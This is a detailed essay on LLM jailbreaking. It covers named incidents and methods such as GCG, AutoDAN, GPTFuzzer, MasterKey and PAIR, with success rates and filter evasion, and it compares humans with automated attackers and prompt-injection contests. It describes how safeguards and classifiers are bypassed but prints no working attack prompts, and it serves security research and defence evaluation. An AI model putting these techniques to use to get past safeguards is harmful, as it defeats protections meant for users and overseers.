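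Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

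This account comes entirely from Anthropic, including what it reports of Amazon's findings and the government's reasons, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor. If its comparison with other models is accurate, it strongly supports the claim that the jailbreak was minor, because a jailbreak adds little danger when unrestricted tools already give the same help.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging, but doesn't say by how much. This was to be expected because the classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, however the request is worded, and programmers routinely ask for that behaviour. While the model was offline, Willison quoted a prediction of this problem. The reasoning was that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so nobody could remove the ability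 without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

### Fixes in doubt

Also in June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security startup, had got ChatGPT to make sexualised and graphically violent images. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) says that people first used such prompts to make humorous pictures, and that "small and innocent-looking instructions" got past the filters. OpenAI checks finished pictures as well as prompts, so its output check must have missed these images too.

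OpenAI responded that it had introduced more safeguards "against this type of prompt". This suggests that it is blocking a template or tactic rather than a single wording. But if small changes to a harmless prompt were enough to produce the images, OpenAI has many similar prompts to block.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (December 2026), which draws on an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a security researcher who found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher disclosed them to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Months later, the researcher retried one, an attack called Inception, and reportedly found that Claude was still vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. The researcher thought even the most basic blacklist should have been enough to block them.

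An attack of the same name appears in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a security notice the CERT Coordination Center published that April. The notice describes it as a form of fictional framing that affected several companies' services. If it is the same attack, the tactic had been public for more than a year and a half.

This is one researcher's account of one company. A few successful attempts would not prove that Anthropic did nothing, since a fix that stops 99 attempts in 100 still lets some through. But if the identical prompts work reliably, the company failed at the easiest kind of blocking, most likely because it mishandled the report. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper had argued in August that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

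### How long a new attack takes

If developers block known attacks well, attackers should need longer to find new ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute had experts look for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests about biological misuse. They found one for the earlier system in 10 minutes by using a publicly known vulnerability. For the later system, they had to develop a new attack, which took more than 7 hours. The two attacks worked about equally well.

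That is a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. But the 10-minute attack was already public, and the first developer hadn't blocked it, so the comparison partly measures how well each company kept up with known jailbreaks. It also covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Defences also varied by subject, because developers often build extra classifiers for one subject and leave others exposed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological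 misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Open-weight models are even harder to protect. Anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals and switch off any classifier supplied with it. The developer can't patch downloaded copies, so an attack prompt that works on one will keep working. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

More capable models are not much more resistant to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often they withstood attacks from a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

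CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 within six hours of starting. This is close to the seven hours of the earlier test, although the two tests may have differed in subject and method. In February, the Institute had also introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of human effort needed to find a jailbreak may be becoming a poorer guide to security.

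Fable 5 seems to have held up better, as it still had no known universal jailbreak at the end of June. According to Anthropic, its staff and outside testers, including the US government and the Institute, spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch.

0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models, reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the number of its techniques that worked on Anthropic's models fell from 130 to 91 to 11 over successive releases. It attributes the fall to each release blocking more of the techniques that had worked on the previous one. The counts are comparable only if 0DIN tried the same attacks with the same effort each time.

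FAR.AI's July comparison of four leading models tests blocking more directly, because most of its attacks were already public. FAR.AI gathered published jailbreaks, added a few of its own, and combined them into about 1,500 composite attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Hundreds of these worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. All four models were on the market at the same time, but only two of the developers had managed to block well-known techniques even in new combinations.

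## Why attack prompts were hard to vary automatically, and what changed

FAR.AI used a program to combine published jailbreaks into the attacks that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2023, researchers were only starting to work out how a program could do this. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described existing jailbreaks as "brittle in practice". People had to think them up, because attempts to generate them automatically had had little success. A developer with good filters may be able to keep up when only people can rewrite blocked prompts, but this gets much harder if a program can do it.

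### Why text is hard to vary

Programs could fool image classifiers long before they could jailbreak chatbots. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can calculate how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would affect the classifier, then adjust all the pixels accordingly. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that one to five rounds of this calculation are enough for an attack.

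Text is discrete, which means that it changes in whole steps. A program can replace "chef" with "cook" or "chief", but there is nothing a hundredth of the way from one word to the other. The numbers that stand for tokens don't help, because they are only labels, and tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common. The program has to choose among separate options, and there are a great many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token passages is

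32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

Even if the program changes only one of the 20 tokens, it has about 640,000 options.

Most of these options ruin the text. Suppose the template that disguises football questions as cooking questions starts by introducing a head chef who loves sport. A program that swaps words at random might turn this into a head gravel who loves lamp, leaving the model without a coherent scene to act out. Smaller changes can be harmless or even useful. Random typos made some blocked prompts work again in Shen and colleagues' tests, but typos usually leave the words recognisable.

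The parts of a long template also depend on each other. If the first line introduces a chef and the last line tells the model to answer as the chef, deleting the first line or changing the last one makes the template worse, even if doing both would improve it. A program that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never find that combination.

The program also needs to know whether it is getting closer. Suppose one version of a template has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting an answer and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In a few dozen tries, the program will probably see only refusals from both, so it can't tell which is better. The refusals may not contain clues either. *MasterKey* found that ChatGPT named the policy that a request had broken, while Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat just said that they couldn't help. Successful prompts weren't a reliable guide, because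 other prompts built on the same pattern sometimes failed.

Recognising a successful attack automatically is also difficult. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out that a model may stay in character as a hacker and still decline to explain hacking, or may explain it and add a warning. They counted only replies that gave the explanation as successes. They labelled 7,700 of ChatGPT's replies by hand and tested several automatic judges on a fifth of them. A search for stock refusal phrases identified only 34% of the real successes. OpenAI's moderation tool identified 13%, perhaps because harmful instructions often contain no offensive words. GPT-4 identified 92% but took almost an hour and a half. A small classifier trained on the researchers' labels identified 94% in 37 seconds and wrongly counted 2.7% of the failures as successes.

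Even that error rate causes trouble when real successes are rare. If 100 replies out of 10,000 are real successes, the classifier will find 94 of them and wrongly label about 268 failures as successes. A program that relied on these labels would spend most of its time improving prompts that don't work.

### Searching token by token

The automated attacks of 2023 mostly follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate prompts, scores them, keeps the best and uses those to propose more. The methods differ mainly in what the program changes and how it gets its scores.

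Zou and colleagues built their program, GCG, for white-box access. It leaves the forbidden request unchanged and appends a suffix, a string of extra tokens. It scores each suffix by the probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Wei and colleagues had found that a model that starts to comply tends to continue. The probability of agreement can rise a lot while the model is still refusing, so the program can measure progress that someone with black-box access would not see.

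Access to the weights also makes the number of options manageable. The program uses the weights to estimate which single-token replacements are promising at every position in the suffix. It then tests a sample of these and keeps the best one. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked nearly the same way but considered only one position at each step. When the goal was to make the open model Vicuna produce an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. Two other search methods never succeeded.

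The search still takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image models. But an attacker can reuse the result. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on many requests and several open models at once, then tried them on commercial models. The suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The high rate on OpenAI's models may be because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's replies. That would fit Angell and colleagues' later finding that prompts transfer better between similar models.

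GCG does nothing to preserve meaning, and its suffixes are usually gibberish. A filter can detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If every token in a text had a 1 in 20 chance of following the ones before it, the text's perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity because most of its words are fairly predictable. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a perplexity of 23 for a hand-written DAN prompt and an average between 459 and 1,532 for GCG's prompts, depending on the model under attack.

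Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any prompt whose perplexity was above the highest in a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests. It caught nearly every GCG prompt on all five models. They then changed GCG to optimize for low perplexity as well. The new prompts nearly always passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed a stricter one that checked ten tokens at a time. Giving more weight to low perplexity stopped the attack from working.

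The simple filter also flagged 6% of harmless prompts on average, and the stricter one 9%. Jain and colleagues concluded that a developer could not reject that many harmless prompts, but could send the flagged prompts for further checks. Hand-written prompts pass because they are ordinary prose, so they were harder to block with these filters than the automated attacks meant to replace them.

### Starting from prompts that people wrote

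AutoDAN scores prompts in the same way as GCG, so it also needs the model's weights, but it changes readable text. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. A language model first rewrites a hand-written DAN prompt many times to produce varied versions with roughly the same meaning. The program scores every version and keeps the best ones unchanged. To fill the remaining places, it picks versions partly by score, swaps sentences between some of them and has the language model rewrite some again. It also finds words that tend to appear in high-scoring prompts and uses them to replace near-synonyms elsewhere.

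The program can therefore change several parts of a prompt at once without turning it into nonsense. A simpler version that worked only with whole sentences stopped improving early, while the full version kept finding better prompts.

Llama 2 answered 2% of 520 harmful requests when they came with the original DAN prompt. It answered 45% with GCG's prompts and 61% with AutoDAN's. A perplexity filter cut GCG's rate to zero but didn't affect AutoDAN's prompts, which had perplexities between 37 and 54. AutoDAN's prompts also worked better on requests they weren't made for. A prompt made for one request worked on 28% of the next 20 in the list, compared with 13% for GCG. Prompts made for Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 73% of the time, but prompts made for Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only 6% of the time.

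Much of this success came from starting with a human-written prompt. A basic version of the genetic search succeeded on 27% of requests to Llama 2 without the DAN prompt and 42% when it started from DAN. Using a language model to rewrite the prompts, instead of a program that swapped synonyms, added another 15 percentage points. AutoDAN still needed about 12 minutes per request on a high-end processor, and it did poorly when Llama 2 had a strong system prompt.

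Yu and colleagues' program, GPTFuzzer, needs only black-box access. It adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs and keeping those that reveal something new. Ordinary fuzzers change data at random, which would turn a jailbreak template into nonsense. GPTFuzzer instead uses ChatGPT to write a new template in the same style, combine two templates, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. It inserts the forbidden questions, sends the results to the target model and uses the trained classifier to judge the replies. It adds successful templates to the collection for later rounds. When choosing which template to change next, it favours those with a good record but also tries neglected ones.

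The collection began with 77 hand-written templates. The best of these worked on 99 of 100 questions against ChatGPT but only 20 against Llama 2, where 47 of the 77 did not work on any question. Yu and colleagues then ran GPTFuzzer on Llama 2, starting from only those 47 templates. After 50,000 queries, the best new template worked on 53% of the questions, and at least one of the five best worked on 93%.

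The paper's claim of over 90% success from failed templates comes from the higher figure, which allows five attempts per question. The 53% is in some ways more impressive, because it came from a single template built from prompts that had all failed completely. A blocked template may therefore still contain a useful idea. But failed templates were a poor starting point when the program had fewer queries. On Llama 2, 46 questions had resisted all the human templates. With up to 500 queries per question, GPTFuzzer got answers to 21 of them when it started from the failed templates, and to all 46, using about 22 queries each, when it started from the five best human templates.

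Feedback seems to be essential. Yu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times without telling it which versions worked, and the rewrites did about as well as the human templates. Choosing templates at random, instead of by their past success, cut the success rate of GPTFuzzer's best template on Llama 2 from 60% to 37%.

The GPTFuzzer paper acknowledges that the tool's new templates often share phrases and structures with the old ones, so the tool has trouble finding new kinds of attack. It also leaves the forbidden question unchanged, so a keyword filter might catch the prompt.

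Later work has also benefited from human templates. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, built a search that extends prompts token by token. When they made it favour readable text, its success rate fell by more than ten points on both Llama models they tested. Starting from a hand-written template recovered much of the loss. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Hsu and colleagues' own method all tended to do best when starting from a new template that the team had written.

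### Language models as attackers

*MasterKey* trained a language model, Vicuna, to rewrite jailbreaks. The 85 existing prompts were too few to train on, so the researchers had ChatGPT write variants. They used these to train Vicuna, first to continue jailbreak prompts and then to rephrase them. In the last stage, a rewritten prompt earned one point for each combination of forbidden question and chatbot it succeeded on, and Vicuna learned from both good and bad examples, in effect using feedback from thousands of earlier attempts.

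The researchers then had several models write ten variants of each of the 85 prompts and tested them on 20 forbidden questions. The table shows the share of queries that succeeded, averaged over four topics.

| Prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Rewritten by untrained Vicuna | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 32.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
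| Rewritten by *MasterKey*'s trained Vicuna | 43.7% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.6% |

The untrained Vicuna's rewrites worked much less well than the original prompts on OpenAI's models. Vicuna sometimes obeyed a prompt instead of rephrasing it. In one case it printed only the question placeholder, which left nothing to use as a template. GPT-4 was better at rewriting, and its versions beat the originals on every chatbot.

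Training made the biggest difference on Bard and Bing Chat, where the original prompts had hardly ever worked. But the training data also included a new prompt that the researchers had designed for those two services. They had inferred from response times that both services checked replies while generating them, which the refusals didn't reveal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the researchers' own analysis rather than from automatic variation.

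*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an ordinary language model learns during the attack rather than before it, as *MasterKey*'s attacker does. The attacking model proposes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacking model gets the prompt, the reply and the score back, writes an assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The attacking model can therefore use the information in a refusal, which a program that records only success or failure cannot.

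Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each of 100 harmful requests, with up to three rounds per conversation. PAIR therefore used at most 90 queries per request, while GCG used about 256,000. For comparison, they tried ten of the most popular templates from the Jailbreak Chat website.

| Model | PAIR | Average hand-written template | PAIR's queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | 10 |
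| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% | 24 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% | 56 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 0% | 14 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | none succeeded |

The comparison favours PAIR because it had up to 90 tries at each request, while the figure for hand-written prompts is the average for a single template. Chao and colleagues say that picking the most successful templates biased the comparison the other way. It's also unclear how much revising the prompts helped. They found that many conversations with few rounds worked better than few conversations with many rounds, and an average of ten queries per success on Vicuna suggests that many of the opening prompts worked without revision.

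The judge, Llama Guard, may have made the success rates too low. When Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human experts on 100 replies, Llama Guard missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. They chose it because it rarely counted a harmless reply as a jailbreak (7% of the time). GPT-4 missed only 7% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly counted 16% of the harmless replies.

Differences in how the tests were run make it hard to compare methods across papers. GCG succeeded 45% of the time on Llama 2 in Liu and colleagues' tests but only 2% of the time in those of Chao and colleagues, who gave the model its default system prompt. Liu and colleagues used no system prompt and ran the search for twice as long. GPTFuzzer's five best templates together got Claude 2 to answer more than 90% of questions, while PAIR got no answers from Claude 2.1, but the questions, judges and model versions all differed.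 The tests do show that by October 2023 a program could produce readable jailbreaks in a few dozen queries, and that these worked on some leading models but hardly at all on others.

### Many tries at a small chance

An automated attack can be useful even if each attempt has little chance of working. If every try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is

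1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The attacker would have an even chance after 35 tries.

In practice, the tries are seldom independent. Suppose an attacker has 50 templates, one of which always works while the other 49 never do. The average success rate is 2%, but picking one template at random and sending it 100 times still has only a 2% chance of success, while sending each template once is certain to succeed. Automatic variation therefore helps an attacker much more than resending the same prompt.

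Attempts were far from independent in Gray Swan's public red-team competitions, whose results were published in late 2026. Participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 94% of people who tried 100 times would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) ever did, although the average across all participants was more than 1,200 attempts. Many participants may have given up after a few tries, but skill and the choice of model must also have mattered. In the November competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the most resistant model to 11.4% on the least resistant.

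Repeated attempts also make the attacker easier to detect. At a 2% success rate, an attacker should expect 49 failures before the first success. If monitoring has a 5% chance of flagging each failure, the chance of at least one flag in 49 failures is 92%. *MasterKey* left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its first tests partly because repeated failures got accounts suspended. Yu and colleagues warn that a service may block GPTFuzzer for sending too many queries. An attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, but this takes extra work, and the developer may still notice that the prompts resemble each other.

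Getting past stronger defences can take far more attempts. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that a fully automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries and GPT-5's input classifier with about 800,000. The classifiers flagged many of these queries, but the accounts were exempt from bans.

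### Putting a price on a jailbreak

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring the total computation behind an attack, because a success rate after a fixed number of tries doesn't show how much work went into each try. For each model, a researcher can plot the success rate against the computation used so far to find how much an attacker needs to reach a given rate. The same scale works for hand-written templates, token searches and models that revise their own prompts. The paper argues that developers should aim to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers have, since perfect resistance is not a practical goal.

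FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the cost in dollars. Its toolkit automatically builds the composite attacks from known techniques. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find some of these techniques online in about 15 minutes. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models. They called a combination of techniques universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

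This approach avoids most of the difficulties that held back earlier programs. The toolkit doesn't have to search 10⁹⁰ strings of tokens, because each block is a technique that already makes sense on its own. Even 20 blocks can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some of these combinations will be useless, but testing them takes little effort.

Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report on the tests, puts the cost for the other weak model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. The $14,000 estimate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 240 times the cost for Grok.

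The figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit. A simplified calculation shows why:

expected cost = cost of testing one combination ÷ share of combinations that are universal

Suppose a test costs $10. If one combination in six is universal, an attacker should expect to spend $60. If none of the first 1,400 combinations works, the attacker has spent $14,000 and knows only that universal ones are rare or absent. (These numbers are invented, and FAR.AI's own calculation may be more complicated.)

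The prices are also specific to one toolkit and to an attacker who makes little effort and doesn't learn from the results. FAR.AI found that an expert who learned from them could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models. It also withheld some attacks from the test. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence that the two weak models are insecure than that the other two are safe. Similarly, a model that fails FAR.AI's accompanying Minimal Standard is open to well-known attacks, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

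### What is still hard to automate

In early 2023, programs had great difficulty varying attack prompts. Mechanical changes produced nonsense, weak language models damaged the templates they were supposed to rewrite, and the known prompts provided little material to learn from. Between July and October of that year, researchers worked around each of these problems, mostly by having a better language model write the variants and giving it feedback. Producing readable variants of a known jailbreak is now easy and cheap, so this part of the claim is out of date.

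Finding a variant that works can still be hard. FAR.AI's toolkit found one for Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58, but it never found a universal one for Fable 5. The researchers used the same program on both models, so the difference comes from the defences around them. An attacker facing strong defences may also need so many attempts that the developer notices.

Programs also still depend a good deal on human ideas, so they are better evidence that a machine can vary a tactic than that it can invent one. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and *MasterKey* all started from human-written prompts, and FAR.AI's toolkit recombines known techniques. PAIR needs no finished jailbreak to start from, but its designers told the attacking model which kinds of persuasion to use, such as role-play or an appeal to authority.

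## Human attackers compared with automated ones

People can be strong attackers even if the prompts they write are brittle, because they can change a prompt that fails. Suppose the developer of the cooking assistant blocks the template that passes football questions off as cooking questions. The template will keep failing because its text is fixed, but the person who wrote it can read the refusal, guess what gave the question away and write something different. A fair test of human attackers has to let them do this, and a fair comparison with programs has to give the programs the same opportunity, but few studies have done both.

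### Ninety-two people and a fake news story

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the GPTFuzzer team) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. All had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 out of 10 or lower. The researchers called them novices and the rest experts. In each group, 23 people could ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts and 23 had to work alone. Everyone could make unlimited attempts and stop at any time.

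Novices and experts both got detailed answers, though experts tended to get better ones and some novices got only refusals. Of the 46 novices, 39 tried simply typing the request, which never worked. Small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, didn't work either.

The experts mostly imitated known jailbreaks, often reusing names such as DAN. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind. Some novices presented the request as a way of protecting people, a pretext that was new to the researchers, who had already collected 448 jailbreak prompts from the internet. Everyone who used this pretext got at least one detailed answer.

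Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). With 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The task was also fairly easy. When the researchers tried existing jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, the models complied with requests for misinformation 31% to 40% of the time, depending on the type of jailbreak, and with requests for explicit content 4% to 16% of the time. The study therefore shows that ordinary users could invent jailbreaks for a weakly guarded topic on an old model, but it provides little evidence of how they would do against stronger defences.

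The participants wrote 766 prompts that failed. Yu and colleagues built a prototype to repair them, in which one language model repeatedly reworked a prompt and another rated GPT-3.5's replies for harm. The prototype got GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story using reworked versions of 729 prompts (95%). The other 37 still failed after 100 interactions, the limit the researchers set. These were bare requests of one or two sentences, and the researchers thought they needed something more, such as a fictional setting.

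The failure of one wording was therefore a very poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by revising it. But the prototype is weaker evidence for automation than the 95% suggests, because it worked from techniques and sentences the researchers had taken from successful human jailbreaks. Some of the 766 prompts might also have worked if resent unchanged, since GPT-3.5's replies vary.

### Experienced red-teamers against six programs

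*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) directly compared human attackers with automated ones. The humans were professional red-teamers, nearly all of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. The targets were four versions of a small Llama 3 model, each retrained to resist jailbreaks by a different method.

A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to talk the model into answering one of 240 harmful requests. In some cases, such as when the first attempt only partly worked, another person started over, with at most three people per request. Reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes. Six automated attacks, including PAIR, GPTFuzzer and GCG, used the same requests. The table shows the share of requests that the human and automated attacks got answered.

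| Defence | People | Best single program | At least one of six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

(The programs' figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, because the model is closed.)

Human attackers succeeded more often than automated ones against every defence. The study's best-known claim is that people succeeded over 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks broke at single-digit rates. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but not of RR, which people broke about half the time, or DERTA, which an automated attack could already break fairly often. The defences also ranked differently under the two kinds of attack. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often.

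The comparison was uneven, however, because people could hold a conversation, while each program had to succeed with a single message. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or between five and six each on average. They wanted to include Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates over several turns, but its code wasn't available yet. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from human skill and how much from the extra turns. Two of the programs had a different advantage, since they could see the model's weights.

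The people also had limits. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used a model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to break the model in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. After a total of 240 hours, the red-teamers had recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six programs combined.

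### When programs adapt too

A year later, researchers had built much stronger attack programs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. For most of them, the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations had usually used stored attack prompts, or general-purpose attack programs with little computation. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, used far more computation, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

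One of the 12 was Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR in Li and colleagues' table. The six older programs had a combined success rate of 8.3% against it, and people had 51.7%. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by rewarding it for its more successful prompts, and it succeeded on every request. Unlike the red-teamers, the model received a score that included the probability that the target would produce a harmful reply. It also ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The result shows that tests with the earlier programs had badly understated the defence's weakness, but it does not show that a program would beat people on equal terms.

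Nasr and colleagues also compared the fixed attack template that comes with AgentDojo with an adaptive attack. AgentDojo tests prompt injection against models that handle emails, calendars and similar tools. The adaptive attack was a search program in which a language model reads earlier attempts, along with the target's reactions and scores from a critic model, and writes new versions. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

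| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed template | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (boundary markers) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

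The fixed template almost never worked against GPT-5 Mini, so someone who tested the model only with that template would think it needed no defence. But an attacker who could search for a better version of the template got through in most scenarios, and successful searches usually took fewer than 100 queries.

### People and a search program on the same scenarios

The attacker in that comparison was a program, but Nasr and colleagues also ran a human contest on AgentDojo. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and collectively beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the target's reasoning and tool use, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place.

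In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the search program attacked the same model with the same defence. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69%. This is the closest thing to a direct contest between people and a modern adaptive program, but the contestants' 100% success rate is for the group as a whole. If 20 people each had an independent 20% chance of beating a challenge, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time.

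The search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues thought it would do much better with several runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 97% of the time, though extra runs wouldn't help with scenarios the search could not solve.

Comparing the search with individuals avoids this problem, although only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two beat fewer than it did. So in 2025 a good program was already competitive with a committed individual, though three people are far too few to show where it would rank among skilled attackers. The contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas a program can work through them all in the same way.

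People seemed to need fewer attempts than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues report that the contestants as a group were more efficient, and that the best participant used as few as 50 queries.

The search tried encodings, several languages, poems, computer code and fake system messages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. A program can also raise its score without achieving the real goal. In one experiment, the attacking model repeated a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

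They concluded that human attackers were still often more successful than automated ones. Their results support this when a crowd of people is compared with a single run of one program, but only weakly for individuals.

### What a crowd can find

In a larger contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models in 44 simulated roles, such as a shopping assistant or a system with access to medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prize money. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants eventually got every model to carry out every type of forbidden behaviour.

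That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper's own overall figure, 12.7%, is higher because it counts successes per session, and a session could include several attempts. By that measure, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in material the model read, such as log files. Much of the contestants' success therefore came from prompt injection, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how well people jailbreak chatbots.

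No automated attacker competed, so the contest can't show whether people are better than automated attackers. Some human participants may also have used automation, since the average participant made about 900 attempts in a month, and Nasr and colleagues warn that some people in open contests may submit prompts with a script.

Prompts written by people can keep working after they are recorded. The contest's organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single stored attack was enough to break a model on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest, were vulnerable too. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models tended to transfer best.

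Most of the attacks were closely tailored to one model and one behaviour. But one template, with a slot for the harmful task, worked for 45% to 58% of behaviours on three versions of Gemini and for 33% on two models from other companies. These prompts were the best of a very large number, and the organisers tested them soon after the contest. The results show that a crowd can produce some durable prompts, but they don't establish that a typical hand-written prompt is durable.

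### Models as attackers

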